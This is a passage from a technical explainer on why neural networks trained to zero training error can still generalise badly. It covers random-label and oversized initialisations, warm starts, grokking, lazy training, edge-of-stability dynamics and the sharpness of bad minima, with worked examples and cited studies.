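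Das and colleagues also tested a standard training procedure that combined a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation. With batches of 128, the smallest and largest initialization scales both gave a test accuracy of 94.2 percent. They conclude that whether the initialization still affects the trained network depends on the whole training procedure, not on any one part of it.

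Batch noise contributes too, but slowly at low learning rates. According to Das and colleagues, its total effect grows with the square of the learning rate divided by the batch size. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical analysis of simple networks, in which small batches gradually remove the influence of the starting weights, whereas full-batch gradient descent without regularisation can preserve it.

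### Random errors in the labels

Changing the labels during training can also move the network out of a bad minimum. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) describes training a ResNet-18 from a bad minimum produced by Liu and colleagues' method, where it had perfect training accuracy but only 48 percent test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The training used no weight decay or augmentation, but each time an example appeared, its label had a 20 percent chance of being replaced. Test accuracy rose to within 1 point of what ordinary SGD achieved from a random start.

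At an interpolating solution, ordinary SGD nearly stops because every example is correct and every batch has a gradient close to zero. Replacing a label creates an error that pushes the weights away, in a direction that changes from batch to batch. These pushes average to zero at first order, but the jitter makes the weights drift towards places where the loss curves less steeply. In the experiment, test accuracy rose as the curvature fell.

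Unlike fixed random labels, these errors keep changing, so the network can't memorise them. Label noise is added deliberately, so it counts as explicit regularisation, but it shows that such regularisation need not penalise large weights or change the images. Keeping the weights moving after they fit the data can be enough. The effect was also stronger at higher learning rates, so this experiment again doesn't separate the effect of regularisation from that of step size.

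### When the usual recipe is not enough

Training on correct labels does not always undo the effects of starting with random ones. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) first trained networks on data with up to half of the labels random, then on the full dataset with correct labels. They used four pairs of datasets and architectures, from a small fully connected network on MNIST to a VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet. More label noise in the first stage led to lower final test accuracy, although the networks still fitted their training data almost perfectly.

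All of these runs used AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight decay step. In Das and colleagues' experiments, Adam and AdamW largely erased the effect of oversized starting weights. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that wrong labels have a more lasting effect than large weights do. Changing Adam's momentum settings made little difference, and smoothing its steps helped somewhat but didn't eliminate the gap.

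Lee and colleagues compared several remedies in their hardest case, where the first stage used only a tenth of the images and half the labels were random. L2 regularisation (a penalty on squared weights) and data augmentation each improved test accuracy, but neither raised it to the level of a fresh network. Several methods designed to keep networks easy to train lowered the training loss faster but didn't improve test accuracy.

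The most effective single remedy was to move the weights 80 percent of the way back to their initial values before the second stage. Adding L2 regularisation and data augmentation narrowed the remaining gap. But moving the weights back directly removes most of the bad start, so we can learn little from it about whether gradient descent could have escaped without that step.

This case combines wrong labels with the separate problem of warm starting on partial data, and the optimiser and learning rates also differed from those Liu and colleagues used, so it doesn't contradict the full recovery they found. But it does mean we shouldn't expect weight decay and augmentation to undo every bad start. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) proposes raising the effective learning rate whenever a network needs to replace features it learned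 earlier. It reports better generalisation after warm starts, which again suggests that step size is part of the answer.

### What random labels teach a network

Pretraining on random labels can also speed up later training. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG-16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images with either true or random labels. The second stage was faster than training from scratch in one setup, but slower in another that used a different scale of initial weights and number of random classes. Across a large set of experiments, pretraining very often helped and rarely slowed later training.

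Maennel and colleagues rescaled the weights to their original magnitude before the second stage, so larger weights don't explain this benefit. They trace it largely to the early layers. Even with random labels, the first layer's filters come to reflect the main ways in which small patches of the images vary, such as gradual changes in brightness. To check this, they drew random filters with the same overall statistics as the trained ones. In a small convolutional network, these untrained filters gave almost the whole speed-up.

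Doing the same for all three convolutional layers of another small network raised its test accuracy after 1,000 steps from 53 to 56 percent. So some of what a network learns from random labels can help with the true task, at least early in training. But in both VGG-16 examples, the networks pretrained on random labels trained faster and still ended with lower test accuracy on true labels than networks trained from scratch. The second stage used momentum, so momentum doesn't always remove the damage as fully as it did for Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18.

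Using new images may also matter. Memorising one set of photographs doesn't help a network when it trains on others. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the network trains on the same photographs with their true labels, so it can reuse whatever it learned to tell them apart. This might explain why vanilla SGD needs to change so little there, but neither study tests this directly.

When pretraining slowed the second stage, Maennel and colleagues traced the slowdown to the later layers, where many ReLU units stopped responding to most images soon after the labels changed. This left the network with less usable capacity. Wider layers reduced the problem. If the loss of test accuracy also came from the later layers, replacing the last layers' weights with fresh random ones should repair it. Lee and colleagues tried this on networks first trained on partly mislabelled data, and it beat the other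 basic remedies only in VGG-16, where the last layers hold 18 percent of the weights. In the other architectures, much of the damage therefore seems to lie in earlier layers.

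## Does ordinary training ever stop at a bad minimum?

Ordinary training can stop at a bad minimum even with correct labels and an unmodified loss. The clearest cases come from starting weights that are too large. Starting from a network already trained on part of the data also hurts generalisation, but less. Some networks fit their training data but do badly on new data for a long time before they begin to generalise, which researchers call grokking.

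### Large initial weights

Das and colleagues' experiments with oversized initial weights show how much the starting scale can matter. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, offer an explanation. If a network's output responds strongly to its weights, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to fit the data. Throughout training, the network then behaves like a linear approximation around its starting weights $w_0$:

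$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w_0}(x) + \nabla f_{w_0}(x)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

They call this lazy training. The very wide networks in Du and colleagues' proof are lazy in this sense, because their weights barely move.

A small example shows the drawback of lazy training. Two units without an activation function have the combined output $a_1b_1x - a_2b_2x$, and all four weights start at $s$, so the output is zero for every input. The units are then trained with very small steps on a single example with $x=1$ and target 1. From $s=10$, each weight has to move by only about 0.025, or a quarter of a percent. From $s=0.1$, $a_1$ and $b_1$ grow tenfold to about 1, while $a_2$ and $b_2$ shrink to about 0.01. Both runs fit the example, but only the run from the small start ends with the first unit producing almost all of the output. In a larger network, large relative changes like these let training turn random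 units into useful ones, while a lazy network has to fit the data with units that have barely changed from their random starting state.

A large start can also leave its own random output in the result. In the linear approximation, training adds a correction to $f_{w_0}$ that is just big enough to fit the training examples. On inputs that have little in common with those examples, the network keeps most of its starting output. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, calculate the size of this effect for linear regression without regularisation. With $\alpha$ times as many weights as training examples, where $\alpha > 1$, the mean squared error on new data settles at

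$$\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\,\big(\sigma_0^2 + r\big) + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,D$$

Here $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the starting weights, $r$ is the average square of the true weights and $D$ is the variance of the noise in the targets. Suppose $\alpha=2$, $r=1$ and there is no noise. Starting with all weights at zero gives an error of 0.5, while starting with weights of variance 9 gives an error of 5, five times the error of predicting zero for every input. More training doesn't help, because the formula already gives the error at the end of training.

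Chizat and colleagues separated the effect of large starting weights from that of a large starting function. They paired each hidden unit with a twin that cancelled its output, so every network started out computing zero whatever the size of its weights. They then trained a network with 50 hidden units on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, using targets from a "teacher" network with three hidden units. Test loss rose with the scale of the starting weights until it levelled off at the loss of the linear approximation. Large starting weights therefore hurt test performance even when the starting function is zero. In a two-dimensional version with 15 training points, both small and large starting weights led to almost zero training loss, but the hidden units aligned with the teacher's three only when the starting weights were small.

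Their experiments with deep networks are weaker evidence. Chizat and colleagues multiplied the output of a widened VGG-11 by ten million to force it into the lazy regime on CIFAR-10. Its test accuracy was 61.7 percent, compared with 89.7 percent for the standard version. But its training accuracy was only 61.0 percent, so it never reached a global minimum. They attribute this to poor conditioning, which makes some parts of the linear problem extremely slow to fit.

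Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only networks that fitted their training data equally well. Test error rose with the standard deviation of the starting weights on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (Poggio, Banburski and Liao, 2019) shows similar results for three-layer networks, but the two papers share authors, so this is not independent confirmation. *Theory III* (Banburski, Liao and colleagues, 2019) also links large starting weights to the linear regime and low test accuracy, but lists the reason as an open problem.

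Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, fitted networks to MNIST and CIFAR-10 from initial weights of different scales. Test loss rose roughly as the cube of the final weight norm, so doubling the norm made the loss about eight times as high. The rise in loss probably overstates how much worse the networks generalized. Cross-entropy loss on a misclassified image grows with the size of the output, and in a three-layer network without biases, the output grows as the cube of the weight norm. Larger weights could therefore produce the same cubic rise in loss without changing any predictions. However, test accuracy also differed between the networks, so output scale doesn't fully explain the differences in generalization.

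### Starting from a network trained on part of the data

A company that receives new images every day can update its classifier by continuing to train from yesterday's weights, which is called a warm start. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) found that this often produces a worse classifier than starting again from fresh random weights. The paper compared networks trained to convergence on half of the training data, then on all of it, with networks trained on all of it from fresh random weights. The table gives accuracy on held-out images, in percent.

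| Data and model | SGD, fresh start | SGD, warm start | Adam, fresh start | Adam, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected network | 39.0 | 37.4 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 40.5 | 39.6 | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| SVHN, fully connected network | 76.5 | 75.4 | 76.7 | 69.4 |

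Both halves of the data came from the same source and all the labels were correct, so the order of training alone caused the difference. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, lost less than one point of accuracy. The gap was larger when the first portion of the data was smaller, and a few epochs on that portion were enough to reduce accuracy. When Ash and Adams trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, adding 1,000 images at a time and training to convergence after each addition, the warm-started network fell further behind as the data accumulated.

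Most of these drops in accuracy are small compared with those from a random-label start, which can exceed 25 points. The choice of optimiser mattered more, since on CIFAR-10 a fresh ResNet trained with SGD did 22 points worse than one trained with Adam. Ash and Adams used a learning rate of 0.001 with no schedule and no augmentation, so even the fresh SGD network was far from the best fit its architecture could reach.

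They then tried every combination of three learning rates and four batch sizes in the two rounds of training. Some warm-started networks did as well as fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had in effect lost what they learned in the first round. This agrees with the evidence from random-label and oversized starts that larger steps help a network leave a bad start. Penalties on large weights improved warm and fresh networks alike, so the gap between them remained.

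### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams closed the gap by changing the weights between rounds:

$$w \leftarrow \lambda w + p$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 and $p$ is a small amount of random noise. With $\lambda=0.6$, a ResNet that received CIFAR-10 in batches matched the accuracy of fresh training in much less time.

Their explanation is that a warm-started network is already confident about the old examples, so these hardly contribute to the gradient, and the new examples dominate the next round of training. Shrinking the weights lowers the network's confidence without greatly changing its answers, which lets the old examples help shape the solution again. In a bias-free ReLU network with three layers, multiplying the weights by $\lambda=0.6$ multiplies every output by $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$. With two classes, if the correct class's score led by 10 on an old example, it now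 leads by about 2.2, and the example's gradient with respect to the scores is more than 2,000 times as large.

But lower confidence can't be the full explanation. Shrinking only the last layer also makes a network less confident, and Ash and Adams found that this didn't solve the problem. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking evened out the gradients too, but it slowed training and left part of the gap. Shrinking may also help because smaller weights make each step more effective. In a layer with batch normalisation, shrinking the weights to 60 percent of their length lets the same learning rate turn them almost three times as far. Lyle and colleagues later proposed raising the effective learning rate after a warm start, which relies on a similar idea.

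The method helps much less when a network trains on one fixed dataset. Ash and Adams repeatedly trained a ResNet on all of CIFAR-10, shrinking and perturbing its weights between rounds, and accuracy improved only modestly. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) also studies this use, replacing each trained weight with 40 percent of its value plus 10 percent of a new random weight.

### Grokking

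In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, so $50+60=13$. The full addition table has 9,409 entries. We can train a network on some of the entries and test it on the rest, which it can get right only by finding the rule. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers (the type of network behind language models) could fit the training entries of such tables perfectly and still fail on the rest, until test accuracy rose abruptly much later in training. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), smaller training sets make this delay longer.

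The example with three weights behaves similarly when it starts at $(-10,10,10)$ with the same learning rate and weight decay as before. After 14 steps, both training predictions are within 1 percent of their target, but the prediction for the new input $(1,0,0)$ is still about $-9$. Weight decay then slowly removes what remains of the starting weights. The prediction for the new input becomes positive, which we count as correct, only after about 2,700 steps. Halving the weight decay roughly doubles the number of steps this takes, and without weight decay the prediction stays negative.

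Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, propose a similar explanation for neural networks. They trained networks with the length of the weight vector held fixed, and repeated this for many lengths. Training loss was high for very short weights and close to zero beyond a certain length. Test loss was lowest near some intermediate length $w_c$ and higher on both sides. A network that starts with a length $w_0$ well above $w_c$ quickly finds a nearby fit that generalises badly. If weight decay of strength $\gamma$ then shrinks the weights exponentially, the network reaches the better region after a time

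$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

To test this, they trained a network on 100 examples labelled by another network of the same design. When the starting weights were half the standard size, the network generalised quickly at every strength of weight decay. At twice the standard size, it generalised quickly with strong weight decay and late with weak weight decay. Without weight decay, it did not generalise within 100,000 steps. The time to fit the training data was the same for all strengths between 0.03 and 1, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the strength, as the formula predicts.

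Liu, Michaud and Tegmark also produced grokking on ordinary data. On MNIST, they had to cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarge the starting weights. With 1,000 film reviews and starting weights six times the usual size, a network fitted its training data within 100 steps but didn't begin to generalise until about step 1,000. The effect was weaker than in arithmetic. It is caused by a mismatch between training and test error, which disappeared when they used the full set of reviews.

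Networks trained on arithmetic tables can show grokking without enlarged starting weights, and the three authors attribute this to how the network represents numbers. In ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 96, if the network places the numbers in order along a line, all pairs with the same sum look alike to its later layers, which then have only 193 sums to learn. If it places the numbers at random, it has to memorise thousands of separate pairs, which takes much larger weights. A starting scale that suits the random arrangement is therefore too large for the orderly one. A poor representation lowers accuracy by a few points on image data, but in arithmetic it can reduce accuracy from perfect to chance. When the authors kept the weights small throughout training, the delay on arithmetic almost vanished.

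### Is the early fit a minimum or a slow stretch?

Whether training stops depends on the loss it minimises. With squared error and no weight decay, a network that fits its training data exactly is at a global minimum, where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stays there. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, so the same weights are no longer a minimum of the total. They lie on a very gentle slope along a valley where the squared error is close to zero.

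Muscarnera and colleagues use this picture to shorten the wait. They treat the loss near the early fit as a quadratic bowl that is flat in some directions. Along those directions only weight decay acts, so plain gradient descent needs a number of steps in proportion to $1/(\lambda\eta)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $\eta$ the learning rate. They switch to momentum once the network has fitted its data, and keep the fraction

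$$\beta = 1 - 2\sqrt{\lambda\eta}$$

of the previous movement at each step, which is the most they can keep without making the weights oscillate. The number of steps then grows as $1/\sqrt{\lambda\eta}$. For $\lambda=0.01$ and $\eta=0.1$, this lowers the scale from about 1,000 steps to about 30. On modular addition, their method generalised sooner than standard optimisers did, as we would expect if the delay comes from a shallow slope.

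A drift towards shorter weights helps only if short weights suit the task. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, show how much the choice of norm can matter in linear regression when most of the true weights are zero. In the three-weight example, the solution with the smallest usual norm is $(2/3,1/3,1/3)$, but the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is $(1,0,0)$, with a sum of 1 instead of 4/3. If the true weights are $(1,0,0)$, minimising that sum recovers them exactly. Kur and colleagues prove that, with far more weights than noiseless examples, a slight change in the norm can move the solution from exact recovery to an error no better than that of always predicting zero, even though training error is zero in both cases.

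That theorem compares finished solutions and doesn't cover how training moves between them. According to Kur and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues proved the complete sequence of early fit, long delay and late improvement, but only for linear regression with a penalty on squared weights. The 2024 survey describes a related account for networks, in which large starting weights first favour a lazy solution and weak weight decay later favours one with a small norm or a wide margin.

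Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, instead compare the early fit to glass, a liquid that cooled too fast for its molecules to form a crystal. They argue that gradient-based optimisers "cool" the weights too quickly and trap the network in a minimum that doesn't generalise, even though solutions that do generalise occupy far more of the weight space. Their optimiser, which explores the weight space more widely, removed the delay in generalising without limiting the weights, and found solutions with a large norm that still generalised.

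This result is hard to explain if networks generalise because their weights are short. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) also cites reports of grokking without weight decay and with a growing norm. It concludes that the norm controls the delay when it sets the scale of the network's output, but has less or no control in networks with normalisation layers and on tasks whose solution isn't tied to one norm. So the slow-slope explanation is well supported when weight decay is the main force on the weights after the network has fit the training data. In other settings something else must move the weights, which the glass account at least allows for.

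### Why these cases are rare in practice

Networks can generalise poorly after starting from large initial weights, after a warm start, or before grokking for the same reason. Once a network fits its training data, the gradient shrinks, so the effect of earlier weights on its predictions for new inputs can remain. With large initial weights, this effect is random. After a warm start, it comes from fitting fewer examples. In grokking, it often comes from a solution memorised earlier in the same run, which further training eventually removes.

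Common practice prevents most of this, partly by accident. Engineers choose starting weights that keep signals from growing or dying out as they pass through the layers. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark note that the norm of these weights is usually no larger than the norm that generalises best. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* finds that small starting weights combined with early stopping limit a network's effective complexity. Lazy training is still a risk in extremely wide networks, because standard initial weights lead to it as the width of every layer approaches infinity, but Chizat and colleagues argue that networks that perform well are far from that limit.

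Weight decay and data augmentation help too, as they did in Das and colleagues' experiments. Banburski and colleagues point out that augmentation may supply more distinct images than the network has weights, in which case the network is no longer overparameterised. Large datasets make grokking less likely, and a practitioner who stops training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving may never see it.

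Warm starts are harder to avoid, because retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute. Ash and Adams report that such retraining is still common in active learning, where researchers choose new examples to label in rounds. Pretraining on one dataset and then training on another is also a warm start, and it often helps. When Ash and Adams varied the size of the second dataset, pretrained networks tended to do better than randomly initialized ones when it was small, but often did worse as it grew. The researchers could not predict whether or at what size this would happen, but shrinking and perturbing the pretrained weights did at least as well as the better of the two starting points.

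## Are bad minima sharper, and are their basins smaller?

Bad minima made with a poisoned loss are usually sharper than the solutions ordinary training finds, and their basins are estimated to be a tiny fraction of the size. This could explain why training rarely ends at one, either because gradient descent can't settle at a very sharp minimum or because it is unlikely to reach a very small basin. Both explanations have some support, but some bad minima are as flat as a minimum can be, and some sharp minima generalise very well.

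### Measuring sharpness

Sharpness is how fast the training loss rises when the weights move slightly away from a minimum. Because the gradient is zero there, the rise depends on the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, called the Hessian. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature of the loss in the direction of its eigenvector. Moving a short distance $\delta$ in a direction with curvature $a$ raises the loss by about $a\delta^2/2$. Some researchers measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue, and others use the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

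In the earlier two-weight example, where the loss is $(vw-1)^2$, the curvature at a global minimum is zero along the curve of minima and $2(v^2+w^2)$ across it. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is therefore 4 at $(1,1)$ but about 200 at $(10,\,0.1)$.

Wu and colleagues point out that good and bad minima are equally sharp in a linear model with squared error, because the Hessian depends only on the inputs. In the example with three weights, the curvatures are 3, 1 and 0 at every minimum, including the good fit $(1,0,0)$ and the bad fit $(-9,10,10)$. In a network with several layers the Hessian also depends on the weights, so two perfect fits can differ in sharpness.

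### The step-size limit

Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate. Suppose there is one weight, and the loss near the minimum $w^*$ is $\frac{a}{2}(w-w^*)^2$. The gradient is $a(w-w^*)$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{t+1}-w^* = (1-\eta a)\,(w_t-w^*)$$

Each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta a$. If $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

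*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a curvature of 20. Each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $-0.8$ at a learning rate of 0.09, and by $-1.2$ at a learning rate of 0.11. If both runs start 0.01 from the minimum, after 50 steps the first is about 0.0000001 away and the second about 91. With many weights, the same calculation applies separately to each eigenvector of the Hessian, so one direction with curvature above $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, is enough to drive the weights away from the minimum.

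Cohen and colleagues show that momentum raises the limit on curvature. The standard form, which keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the previous movement, allows curvatures up to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, or $3.8/\eta$ when $\beta=0.9$. Momentum enabled Liu and colleagues' networks to recover from their random-label start. The formula suggests that a stricter limit on sharpness was not the reason, although the formula covers only full-batch training.

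Cohen and colleagues credit Wu, Ma and E with proposing in 2018 that this kind of instability acts as a hidden form of regularisation. Wu, Ma and E had also noticed that gradient descent tended to finish at a sharpness of about $2/\eta$. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment that fits their argument. Researchers used full-batch gradient descent to train a network almost to completion on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and then switched to SGD. The network left the minimum it had been approaching and settled at another with a slightly lower test error.

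SGD can move away from a minimum that full-batch gradient descent would converge to, because each batch has its own curvature. Suppose that, in one direction, three of four training examples have zero curvature and the fourth has a curvature of 40. The average is 10, so with a learning rate of 0.1, full-batch gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. SGD with one example at a time doesn't move in this direction on the first three examples, but on the fourth it multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $-3$, so it moves away. A weight that affects the output on only one training example, such as one that forms a bump in a bump network, could produce this pattern.

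With larger batches, the sharpness limit for SGD is close to the limit for gradient descent. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that reducing the batch size can only lower the limit. It also shows that SGD has the same limit as a method that takes a single-example step with a probability of roughly one over the batch size, and a full-batch step otherwise. With batches of 128, only about one step in 128 differs from gradient descent. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows instead that the trace of the Hessian at a stable minimum is at most $2/\eta$. This can be much stricter than a limit on the largest curvature, since thousands of small curvatures can add up to a large trace.

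### The edge of stability

Gradient descent often trains right at the step-size limit. Cohen and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent and measured the largest eigenvalue during training. With a very small learning rate, the eigenvalue rose almost throughout training. With a learning rate of 0.01, it rose to the limit of 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth in the steepest direction. The training loss spiked about 215 steps later, but the run didn't diverge. The loss kept falling unevenly while the eigenvalue stayed at or just above the limit.

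In another run, they trained at the edge with a sharpness limit of 200, then cut the learning rate to raise the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately rose again and stopped at the new limit. The learning rate therefore holds down a sharpness that would otherwise keep growing. When they trained a VGG network with nearly infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simple function with the same behaviour and explains why its final sharpness is just below $2/\eta$. Wang and Roberts (2026) attribute part of the effect to the directions of greatest curvature, which rotate during unstable periods. According to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, they found that these instabilities guide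 training towards flatter regions.

Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim that sharpness affects generalisation. The limit also excludes fewer bad classifiers than it may seem to, because cross-entropy loss flattens as the network becomes more confident. With two classes, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's lead is about 0.0066 at a lead of 5 and 0.000045 at a lead of 10. If the correct class leads by 5 on every training example, doubling the last layer's weights reduces this second derivative almost 150-fold, while the squared gradients of the scores grow at most fourfold. The loss becomes much flatter, but the network still gives the same answers, including its wrong answers on the test set.

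Liu and colleagues' vanilla SGD runs confirm that the limit doesn't exclude every bad minimum. The full-batch limit was only 20 at the start of their second stage but rose to 2,000 as they lowered the learning rate.

### What can a network at a stable minimum compute?

For small networks with a single input number, the step-size limit does exclude bump networks. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and a loss of half the mean squared error. They call a minimum stable if its sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. For a perfect fit, their bound reduces to an earlier result:

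$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta}-\frac{1}{2}$$

The output of a ReLU network is made of straight pieces, so the integral is the sum of its changes in slope, each multiplied by a weight $g$. This weight depends on the training inputs. It is largest in the middle of the data and falls to zero at the two outermost points.

We can apply this to the earlier bump network, which outputs $-1$ everywhere except near its training points at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The theorem requires a smooth loss, so we must move each bend very slightly off its training point. With a half-width of 0.01, the network's slope changes by 200, 400 and 200 around the middle point, where $g$ is between 0.03 and 0.05. Weighted by $g$, these changes sum to about 30, so gradient descent can settle at this network only if its learning rate is below about 0.03. Reducing the half-width to 0.001 lowers the largest possible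 learning rate to about 0.003. The correct network, which outputs 1 everywhere, has no bends, so the bound allows any learning rate up to 2.

The same reasoning applies to noisy labels. Qiao and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced inputs whose targets are pure noise, the sharpness of any perfect fit grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. If the number of examples doubles, the largest learning rate at which gradient descent can fit them all therefore falls to about a quarter of its previous value. At a fixed learning rate, the stable solutions eventually stop fitting the noise as examples are added, and the gap between their training and test errors shrinks towards zero in the interior of the data. A learning rate that is too high also excludes the true function if that function bends a lot.

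However, the bound is weak at the edges. In the bump network, the two outer bumps contribute only about 0.5 of the total of 30. This weakness matters a great deal when the network has many inputs, but hardly at all when it has one, because most of the data can then lie well inside the edges.

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to inputs spread evenly through the unit ball in $d$ dimensions. The outer tenth of the radius contains 10 percent of the ball's volume in one dimension, 65 percent in 10 and over 99.99 percent in 100. The weight on a bend at distance $t$ from the centre shrinks roughly as $(1-t)^{d+2}$. At $t=0.9$ this is $10^{-3}$ in one dimension and $10^{-12}$ in 10. In high dimensions, most of the data therefore lies where the limit on sharpness hardly constrains the network.

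Stable minima still generalise with enough data, but Liang and colleagues prove that the error can shrink as slowly as $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. At that rate, halving the error may take about 45 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 1,400 times as much in 20. For networks that weight decay keeps to a small norm, the known rate is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data in any dimension.

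They also observed the problem in networks trained to learn a linear function of 10 inputs from 512 noisy examples. With a learning rate of 0.9 and no weight decay, each hidden unit was eventually active on at most about 10 percent of the data but kept large weights. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise level. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, the units stayed active on much more of the data and the error was 0.055. A unit that is active on only a few examples barely affects the average curvature, so it can memorise their noise without making the minimum sharp.

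These theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly through a ball. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values, but photographs are far from evenly spread, so we can't infer from the theorems how badly image classifiers at flat minima could generalise.

### A flattest minimum that fails on every unseen input

A network can be as flat as possible and still learn nothing beyond its training set. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) prove this in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* for inputs made of $d$ numbers, each $1$ or $-1$, where the correct output is the product of the first two. These inputs are the corners of a cube in $d$ dimensions. A ReLU unit with a bias can be nonzero at one corner and zero at all the others, so a network with one unit per training example can output the right answer on each example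 and zero at every other corner. With 30 dimensions and 100 training examples, this network is wrong on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

To see why this network is so flat, consider the trace of the Hessian. At a perfect fit with squared error, the trace is twice the average of $\lVert\nabla f_w(x_i)\rVert^2$ over the training examples. If only one unit is active on an example, with activation $r$ and outgoing weight $a$, then

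$$\lVert\nabla f_w(x_i)\rVert^2 = a^2(d+1) + r^2 \;\ge\; 2\,|ar|\sqrt{d+1} = 2\sqrt{d+1}$$

because $ar$ must equal the target of $1$ or $-1$. The memorising network can choose $a$ and $r$ to reach this minimum exactly, and Wen and colleagues show that no perfect fit does better. But a network with four units that computes the correct rule reaches it too, because only one of the four is active on each input. The formula is the same whether that unit responds to one corner of the cube or to a quarter of them.

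This also explains the contrast with Qiao and colleagues' result. When the inputs lie on a line, a single ReLU unit can isolate only the first or last training point. A bump in the middle needs several units that cancel one another, which makes the minimum sharp.

The result depends heavily on the architecture. Without biases, all the flattest minima for this task generalise once the training set is somewhat larger than the number of dimensions. Wen and colleagues tested networks with and without biases using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights. With 30 dimensions and 100 examples, the network without biases generalised perfectly. With biases, SAM reached a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but the network generalised much worse. Its test performance began to decline after about 4,000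 epochs.

A third architecture, with a simplified form of layer normalisation, also has a flattest minimum that fails to generalise, but SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than flatness must have determined which minimum SAM reached. Low sharpness therefore does not guarantee good generalisation, and it is not the only reason that methods which seek it succeed.

### How sharp are the bad minima that researchers have found?

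Much of the interest in flat minima comes from a comparison of batch sizes. According to Huang and colleagues, Keskar and colleagues reported in 2017 that large batches lead to sharper minima and that these generalise worse. Fan and colleagues likewise found that larger batches led to smaller basins and lower test accuracy on MNIST.

But the solutions in such comparisons are all fairly good. Wu and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on 10,000 MNIST digits, both with full batches and with batches of 128. Average test accuracy was between 96.9 and 97.9 percent with full batches, and between 97.9 and 98.5 percent with batches of 128. We can learn little from differences this small about minima that do no better than guessing on test data.

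Wu and colleagues compared the Hessians of ordinary solutions with those of bad minima produced by training with wrongly labelled attack data. In their small convolutional network, most eigenvalues were close to zero at any solution, but the largest ones were much larger at bad minima. For a ResNet-32 they could only estimate the overall size of the Hessian, which again tended to be larger at bad minima. But the results varied a good deal, and their measure couldn't rank solutions with similar test accuracy.

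Huang and colleagues found the same difference in their poisoned networks. The loss rose much faster around the poisoned SVHN network than around the ordinary one. Their explanation is that small changes to the weights make the decision boundary wiggle, and a bad solution's boundary runs so close to its training points that a slight wiggle misclassifies many of them.

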